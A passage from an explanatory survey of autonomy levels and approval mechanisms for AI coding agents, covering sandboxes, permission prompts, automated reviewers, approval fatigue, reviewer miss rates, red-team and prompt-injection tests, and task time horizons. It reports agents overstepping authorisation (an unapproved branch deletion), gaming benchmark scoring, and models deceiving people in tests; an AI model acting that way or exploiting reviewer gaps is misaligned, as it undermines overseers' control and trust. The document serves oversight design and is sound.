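| Safin and Balta (agency) | What the agent can reach and change | L3 for listing branches, L5 for deleting them |
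| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission | At least C3; it acted as if it had A4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of the program | A multi-step agent, or fully autonomous if its command counts as new code |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Who sets the objectives | 1 or 2 out of 3, because the user set the goal |

The agent could be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and at the bottom of Adewumi and colleagues'. Both placements would be correct, because an agent can write its own commands while pursuing someone else's goal. But a rule against "fully autonomous" agents would cover this one only under the first definition.

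Even the names of the levels can mislead. Lassiter and Bent compare Feng and colleagues' scale, which is based on the user's role, with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which is based on the AI's role. "Consultant" is the second level on the earlier scale, where the AI helps only when a person calls on it. It is the third level on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is the consultant and the agent does the work.

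Placing the agent at L4 reveals a different problem. An L4 agent stops before a consequential action only if it recognises the action as consequential, and this one apparently treated the deletion as routine. The user was therefore only an observer of the deletion, despite being assigned the role of approver. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that getting an agent to recognise consequential actions reliably is an open problem.

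### What a single number hides

Sheridan and Verplank wrote their original table for "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues object that later researchers applied it to whole jobs, where the level of autonomy depends on how one defines the task. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. The cars were designed to complete a course with no driver, but they couldn't have gone to a shop for groceries.

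Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a serious mistake, but its autonomy level may not reflect this. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of making a serious mistake at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one in 10 steps and an 87 percent chance in 200. An L4 agent that never recognises a reason to stop would be rated L4 on both tasks.

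Scales based only on the user's role leave out the agent's reach. Safin and Balta's agency scale adds it, but agency, too, varies in more ways than one number can describe. The scale puts an agent that reads public laws and one that reads every patient's medical records at the same level, L3. It also puts a $5 payment and a $5 million payment at L5 if neither is easy to reverse.

**Delegation** can raise autonomy without changing any one agent's level. Safin and Balta point out that this happens when a specialised agent takes over a subtask from a person. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent could remain at L4 with no person approving anything. Zheng and colleagues address this by assessing the whole system. Each part of their drilling-data system is C3 on its own, but together the parts can pursue a broader goal, which makes the system C4.

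Johnson and colleagues also question whether a higher level always gives the machine more power. A computer that only narrows the options may control the decision if the person has no other way to learn the options, even though it seems to have little autonomy. The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues supports this concern, since the analysts made every final choice but usually sided with the agent.

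Giving each action its own level is a simple way to fix some of these problems. The branch agent could list branches with the user as observer and delete them only with the user as approver. Safin and Balta describe two ways to do this within one workflow. A checkpoint always stops the agent at a fixed step, however confident it is, while an escalation lets the agent decide when it needs help. A checkpoint before every deletion would have stopped the branch agent, whereas an escalation would have worked only if the agent had noticed the ambiguity.

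Johnson and colleagues want designers to go further and list what the person and the machine need from each other. A person can't usefully approve an action without knowing the machine's reasons and how confident it is. Two systems at level 5 may therefore offer very different protection, depending on what they show the approver.

The main defence of levels is that people will use them. Zheng and colleagues argue that lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to apply the same scheme and may ignore one that is too complicated. This is a good reason to use a short label, provided it comes with the action it applies to and the systems the agent can reach.

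There is less reason to think the scales can predict how well people and machines will work together. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to another researcher's critique, agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Sheridan later doubted that dividing work between people and automation could become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

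### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They start from the errors that language models already make. In a system that makes one tool call, an error may lead to the wrong tool. In a system that takes many steps, one error can cause others. If the system can also write and run any code, nothing limits the effects of its errors, and the code could override the controls people rely on to stop it.

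"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares the benefits and risks of agents across values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more autonomous agent needs less guidance. But the paper concludes that the risks to people grow too, and that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance. Its greatest concern is safety, partly because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use stolen information to find more victims. The argument is based on a review of products and earlier research, not on accident rates measured at different levels of autonomy.

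Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of system, one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They cite tests in which models deceived people or changed their goals, and they reject any future date after which full autonomy would become acceptable. They also cite opposing views, such as Riesen's (2022) moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably follow the laws of war. They reply that Riesen does not explain whose laws would apply or how anyone could verify that reliability.

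An agent's danger depends on what it can affect as well as on how much control its user gives up, and this is the best answer to Mitchell and colleagues. Safin and Balta's legislation monitor works without approval but can't change an official record, so it could easily be safer than an agent that makes payments on command, which can lose money through one careless instruction. Feng and colleagues similarly accept that L5 agents may be justified in a closed environment where their actions can't affect the outside world. They add that a user's intervention can make the result worse if the material is too complex for the user to understand.

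This answer refutes the claim that more autonomy always means more risk, but much of the case against full autonomy remains. A monitor that can only read is not fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, because it works within predefined constraints. The same may be true of an agent that writes code in a sandbox. Both sides would therefore accept some agents that work without approval, as long as the limits on them hold.

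They disagree more clearly about an agent that can write any code, affect important systems and continue without its user. A sandbox no longer limits the damage such an agent can do, so the case for full autonomy depends on showing that human intervention makes results worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that this may be possible to show in some cases, but they don't show it. Even if a user's corrections usually made the work worse, that would not justify removing the user's ability to stop a harmful action.

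## Who approves each action

Coding agents have four mechanisms for holding back harmful actions, and most products combine them.

| Mechanism | What it takes in | What it decides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow and deny rules | The tool's name and the command, folder or web domain | Whether to run the action, block it or ask | Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date |
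| Sandbox | The files and network addresses a running command tries to reach | Whether the command can reach them | Setup, and delays when the work needs something outside |
| Permission prompt | The proposed action, shown to a person | Whether this one action may run | The person's time and attention, while the agent waits |
| Automated reviewer | The user's request and the proposed action | Whether the user's request covers the action and the risk is acceptable | Extra model calls, and mistakes in both directions |

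### Fixed rules

According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules, which a team can store with its code so that every developer shares them. Deny rules apply even in the mode that otherwise lets everything run.

A rule is instant and consistent, but it applies regardless of what the user wanted. A rule against `git push origin --delete` would have stopped the agent that misread "clean up old branches", but it would also have stopped an agent whose user had named the branch to delete.

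Long lists of rules take work to maintain. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, includes the example of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company. The company's engineers used to compile lists of approved commands by hand, but Claude Code still rejected commands that combined several steps.

### Sandboxes

OpenAI's Codex relies heavily on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that users control separately. The sandbox mode determines which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

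By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in its working folder but has no network access. The operating system enforces these limits. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works on macOS, Linux and Windows.

The default sandbox also makes Git's records read-only. Under these settings, the branch agent could have listed the branches recorded on the user's machine. Deleting a local branch changes Git's records, and deleting a remote one requires the network, so Codex would have needed approval for either.

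| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex does |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | Reads files, and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
| Read-only | Never | Reads files and never asks for more |
| Workspace write | On request | Edits and runs commands in its folder, and asks before it goes further |
| Workspace write | Never | Does what it can within the folder and never asks for more |
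| Full access | Never | Runs anything, with no sandbox and no approvals |

Turning off the prompts therefore doesn't give the agent more access. Codex used to offer another policy, "untrusted", which required approval for every command that changed anything, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI retired it in August 2026, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026).

The main drawback of a sandbox is the configuration it requires. Anthropic says that each new capability needs its own setup, and that tasks requiring the network or the host machine break the isolation. The rules can be detailed. For its own staff, OpenAI allows Codex to contact expected web domains, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

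A sandbox also doesn't check whether the work inside it is any good. An agent confined to one folder can still ruin every file there. This is probably why Codex recommends editing access for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders.

### Permission prompts and Claude Code's modes

A permission prompt lets a person apply knowledge that the permission rules don't contain, such as a colleague's plans for a branch. Claude Code's prompt shows the proposed command with a short description, such as `npm test` with the label "Run the test suite". The user can allow it once, allow it and skip prompts for similar commands, or refuse. Some prompts also offer a switch to auto mode, in which an automated reviewer handles most approvals. If the user adds a comment to a refusal, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working. A refusal without a comment normally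 ends the agent's turn.

If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the permission for all future work in that repository. For file edits, the permission ends with the session.

The user's permission mode determines which actions bring up a prompt. Anthropic currently lists six.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folders, and a few other actions that need no approval | Sensitive work and unfamiliar code |
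| Accept edits | Reading, editing, and common file commands such as moving and copying | Code the user is reviewing as it changes |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that the automated reviewer approves | Exploring code before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, subject to automated checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reading and pre-approved tools; Claude Code refuses anything that would need a prompt | Scripts that run with nobody present |
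| Bypass permissions | Everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

These descriptions are slightly simplified. Even in bypass mode, for example, Claude Code by default asks before it deletes certain critical folders.

Unlike Codex's two settings, a Claude Code mode mostly controls which actions need approval, not what the agent can access. Anyone who chooses bypass mode has to isolate the agent separately, so Anthropic recommends the mode only for machines that are already cut off from anything important.

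### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they have to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 that they approved 97 percent. These rates don't necessarily mean users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habits among OpenAI's own staff. Frequent prompts led some people to switch to full-access mode, which left them less protected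 than if Codex had asked them less often.

To measure how well people catch bad commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

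The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The overlap can be worked out from the published counts:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone, so people like these testers would add very little as a second check.

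Testers stopped about 17 percent of planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue also can't explain the whole result, because testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session.

One likely reason is that the testers had little at stake, since they were not working on their own code or a real project. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Each person was tested on only one command, so we can't tell from the study whether a few people were consistently careful or everyone was occasionally lucky. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the reviewer's 89 percent may not apply when the danger depends on what the user meant. Finally, Anthropic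 was testing its own product shortly before making it the default.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also don't describe ordinary use, because the sample included only flagged sessions.

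### How auto mode works

Auto mode sorts actions before it reviews any of them. Anthropic describes three groups:

1. **Actions that can't change anything**, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any command.
2. **Edits inside the project folder** also run immediately, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
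3. **Everything else** goes to the automated reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests, and changes to files outside the project.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so it judges the action itself rather than the agent's argument for it.

A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision on each action and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same evidence and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the extra reasoning.

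The reviewer's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company, and changing shared systems. The reviewer also checks what the user authorised, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but a company can add its own servers and services.

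When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is present.

OpenAI says its equivalent, Auto-review, checks only actions that would otherwise have needed a person's approval, and anything allowed inside the sandbox runs without review. Turning it on changes who answers the requests but does not expand the agent's permissions, according to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"). Auto-review rejects actions with critical risk and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run.

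Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so the reviewer cut interruptions more than 200-fold.

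Most of the 10,000 actions didn't need a judgment about intent, because the sandbox had already limited what they could do. Cursor also uses rules and sandboxing to reduce the reviewer's work. It reports that its reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks and that about 7 percent of chats in this mode include an interruption. The two products' refusal rates don't show which reviewer is stricter, because each reviews a different mix of actions.

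These reviews use computing time. OpenAI says Auto-review can add to a customer's Codex usage. Anthropic stopped charging for the reviewer on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

### Blocked work and missed dangers

In March 2026, Anthropic published two error rates for auto mode. Auto mode wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees (0.4 percent). It missed about nine of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised (17 percent).

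Neither figure means much alone. A reviewer that blocked everything would miss no dangers, and one that allowed everything would never interrupt harmless work. Anthropic's results for the two stages show the trade-off:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first stage alone would have caught more overreach, but it would have blocked one ordinary action in 12. At that rate, a session would typically reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 ordinary actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 ordinary actions to reach the limit through false alarms.

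How much the misses matter depends on how often agents overreach. Suppose they do so in 10 of every 10,000 actions. At the published rates, the reviewer would stop about eight of these and let two through, while wrongly blocking about 40 harmless actions. Five out of six refusals would be false alarms. A false alarm usually means one retry, but one missed action could destroy a database, so the two misses could still do more damage than all 40 false alarms.

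The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The sample also includes only overreach that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. An independent test on ambiguous tasks found more misses.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial safety improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who had carefully approved every action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

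Anthropic has since improved the reviewer in response to artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research built to find its weaknesses. Across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. These rates aren't comparable with the 17 percent because the attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, only 0.09 percent succeeded against recent Claude models. The models themselves evidently provided most of the protection in this test, so it is weak evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

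On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans. Users and administrators can still choose another mode.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that an automated reviewer is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that the reviewer still allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach, which would limit the damage from any mistake, whether a person or a model had approved the action.

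### From approving to monitoring

Before auto mode existed, many experienced users had already stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

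Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. A 9 percent interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

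The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In 17 percent of cases, the reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists.

On the most complex tasks, the agent also paused on its own to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the study's summary, which Kostov reproduces in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops), and in 11 percent it asked for approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as plan mode may have prompted some of them.

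Anthropic's other customers, who build their own agents on its models, also had less human involvement on complex tasks. People were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. It rated 0.8 percent of all calls as irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

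Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The testers' poor performance supports not requiring approval for every action. Monitoring and intervening are harder when an agent works overnight, since nobody is watching. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

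Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed vary their supervision by action. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once but checks the agent's reviews of other people's code before they go out. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, approves each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so these examples don't show how common such habits are.

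### What developers say they check

Many people who use coding agents do not seem to take such selective care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent did so often or very often for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services.

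How carefully developers reviewed code was a poor predictor of how carefully they approved actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers review code after the work is done, when they can see exactly what changed. When they respond to a permission prompt, they have to predict the action's effects, which may never appear in the code. Only 20 percent of respondents kept or checked a log of the agent's actions.

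Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve actions more freely may run into more problems, but a single survey can't show which came first.

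Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't report using more safeguards to compensate.

Although 83 percent of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63 percent found at least half of the ten listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. When asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 66 percent of those who gave usable answers wanted more reliable work, and 59 percent wanted to see what the agent was doing, limit what it could access, or undo its mistakes.

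These habits are self-reported. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask which commands respondents had already set rules to allow. The sample was also not representative. They recruited volunteers online and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones.

Respondents also rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing, on a five-point scale. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1 percent. The rest reflects measurement error and anything the model left out, including how each developer varied autonomy from one activity to another. Two people on the same team may therefore give the same agent very different amounts of freedom for the same job.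 Wu and colleagues recommend that teams decide together which actions agents can take freely, which need approval and who checks the effects.

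## Setting the level of autonomy for a type of task

A team can agree on who approves what by going through a task one action at a time. Written estimates give colleagues something specific to disagree about. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the actions the task needs and the systems each one reaches. Upgrading a library might involve reading files, editing them, running tests, downloading a package and publishing the result.
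2. Estimate *p*, the chance that the agent gets each action wrong.
3. Estimate *d*, the chance that a person or a test detects the mistake before it does lasting harm.
4. Estimate the loss either way. A mistake detected in time costs a repair, *F*. Otherwise it causes an unrecoverable loss, *U*.
5. Estimate *R*, the cost of one review, and *c*, the share of mistakes the reviewer would catch.
6. Decide whether each action runs freely, goes to an automated reviewer, waits for a person, or stays out of the agent's reach.

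### When a review pays for itself

If nobody reviews an action, the average mistake costs

*L* = *d* · *F* + (1 − *d*) · *U*

A review is worthwhile when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

*p* · *c* · *L* > *R*

The table applies the rule to two actions, with invented numbers. An engineer's time costs $90 an hour. Reviewing a code edit takes four minutes, and reviewing a change to a live database takes 20.

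| | Code edit | Production database change |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*p*) | 5% | 2% |
| Chance of detection in time (*d*) | 90% | 30% |
| Cost of repair (*F*) | $20 | $500 |
| Unrecoverable loss (*U*) | $500 | $50,000 |
| Average loss per mistake (*L*) | $68 | $35,150 |
| Share of mistakes the reviewer catches (*c*) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss prevented per review (*p* · *c* · *L*) | $2.04 | $421.80 |
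| Cost of a review (*R*) | $6 | $30 |
| Review each one? | No | Yes |

The agent makes fewer mistakes with database changes than with edits, but reviewing a database change prevents about 200 times as much loss as reviewing an edit. Reviewing every edit would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than about 15 percent of them wrong, while reviewing every database change is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about one in 700.

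Code can still be worth reviewing in batches rather than edit by edit. If an engineer reads 20 finished edits together in 20 minutes and catches the same share of mistakes, the review costs $30 and prevents about $41 of losses.

Making mistakes easier to reverse can reduce losses more than reviewing changes does. Suppose the team takes a snapshot before each database change and runs a check afterwards, and so detects and reverses 95 percent of mistakes in time. The average loss falls to $2,975, and a review then prevents about $36 of losses, only slightly more than the review costs.

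A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one misses. Suppose an automated reviewer stops 83 percent of bad database changes, the share of overreaching actions that Anthropic's reviewer stopped in its March 2026 test. Without the snapshot, a person who catches 60 percent of the remainder prevents about $72 of losses per review. But the testers in Anthropic's later experiment stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer allowed. At that rate, a person would prevent about $6 of losses per review, which takes $30 of their time.

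The rule leaves out the cost of refusing good actions. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 2 percent of them and each refusal wastes $100, that adds about $2 to the cost of a review. Averages are also a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt the company or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. In those cases, a team may reasonably require approval even if a review costs more than the loss it prevents on average.

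### Estimating the error rate

The best evidence for how much autonomy to give an agent is its record on the same action in the same environment. A team can run the agent on past tasks whose correct outcome it knows. It can also have the agent propose actions for a few weeks while people do the work, then count the proposals an expert would have rejected. The agent's own confidence can't replace this record, since agents tend to overestimate their success.

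Small samples provide little evidence about rare mistakes. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent attempts, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/*n*. Thirty attempts without a mistake are therefore compatible with an error rate of about 10 percent, and it takes about 300 to show that the rate is probably below 1 percent.

Someone also has to check the successes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on software tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that agents had gamed the scoring instead of doing the work in at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes.

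An agent's average success rate can hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research staff, in which agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Good benchmark scores also don't guarantee good work on other tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and none met its standard for an employee.

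### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle is the 50 percent time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was then about 50 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't show how long an agent can safely run without supervision.

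To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model had nearly run out of harder tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As of October, Metavert put the doubling time at about 129 days but noted that several newer models had no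 published horizon.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also covers longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

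A 50 percent horizon is the wrong guide for work that needs 99 percent reliability. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *t* is the length of the task, METR's type of curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

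The two horizons for GPT-5 imply that β is about 0.81. Extending the curve to a 99 percent success rate gives a task length of about half a minute.

That figure illustrates how steeply the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises, but it isn't a measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR (2026) also warns that this kind of curve tends to understate the 80 percent horizon and overstate the 50 percent one, so the true drop may be smaller.

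The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that 30-minute tasks were about as difficult for AI as 2-minute tasks, though difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the estimated time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but barely changed the doubling time.

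Even an accurate time horizon wouldn't give a team the error rate for its own recurring task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The team's task could belong to any of these groups.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80 percent horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with estimates from companies' internal use. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison converts one benchmark score into another and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

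### How small errors add up

If an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing *n* steps without one is

P(no mistakes) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, since 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37. To raise that chance to 99 percent, it would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

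An agent can repair many mistakes along the way. If tests let it find and fix nine out of ten, the rate of lasting mistakes falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises to about 90 percent. Shorter runs also help. In the ExxonMobil system that repairs gaps in drilling data, Zheng and colleagues limit each specialised agent to chains of three or four steps because language models are less reliable over longer ones. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success, a four-step chain succeeds about 96 percent of the time.

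An agent's mistakes are rarely independent. How well it understands the request, for example, may affect every later step. The formula is therefore better for showing how demanding a long task is than for predicting the outcome of a particular run.

### Recommended settings for five types of task

The table combines the evidence on planning, reversibility and review. No published standard prescribes these settings, and an organisation's own numbers should override them.

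| Type of task | Plan first? | Who approves | More autonomy if | Less autonomy if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only research | Only for long or expensive searches | Nobody, within approved sources | The sources are public and someone will check the conclusions | The agent can read private data and also reach the open web |
| Edits in a version-controlled project | For large, unfamiliar or sensitive changes | A person reviews the finished change; an automated reviewer handles commands that reach outside the project | The tests are thorough and a sandbox limits the agent | The tests are weak, or the code controls access or security |
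| Messages to outsiders | Agree on the purpose and recipients; for one message, the draft is enough | The sender approves each message | The message follows a fixed template and a delay allows cancellation | It makes a commitment, contains private data or goes to many people |
| Changes to shared production data | Always, including how to reverse the change | Someone who knows the data approves the exact change | The team has tested the recovery method and the change is small and routine | Other people are changing the same data, or the only backup is within the agent's reach |
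| Payments, or medical and legal decisions | Always, with the evidence set out | The person responsible decides each case | For payments only: the amount is capped and the payee is known | The payee is new, the facts are unverifiable or the person affected can't easily appeal |

**Research** can usually run without approval because reading changes nothing. The main danger is that the agent could leak data through a web request. Wrong conclusions can also do harm once someone acts on them. ExxonMobil lets its field-report system search and analyse freely, but Zheng and colleagues describe the system's operating principle as "AI reasons, guardrails verify, human decides".

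For **code edits**, version control makes most mistakes easy to reverse, and an engineer can judge the finished change better than each piece separately. How easily a mistake can be reversed depends on what the code controls. Zheng and colleagues consider a saved code change reversible, but not a command that an agent sends to an industrial chemical process. Planning is optional. Capable models gained little from written plans on routine repairs, but a person reviewing a large change can use the plan to catch a misunderstanding early.

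**Messages** need approval because they can't be taken back once the recipient has read them. A person can also review a short email in under a minute, and may know things about the recipient that the agent doesn't. If the agent uses a fixed template, most of that judgment happens when someone approves the template.

**Production data** errors can cause large losses and are unlikely to be detected, as in the worked example. The agent should plan first mainly because the team must prepare the recovery method before the change. A dry run can show the approver how many records the command will affect, which is more informative than a description of the agent's intent.

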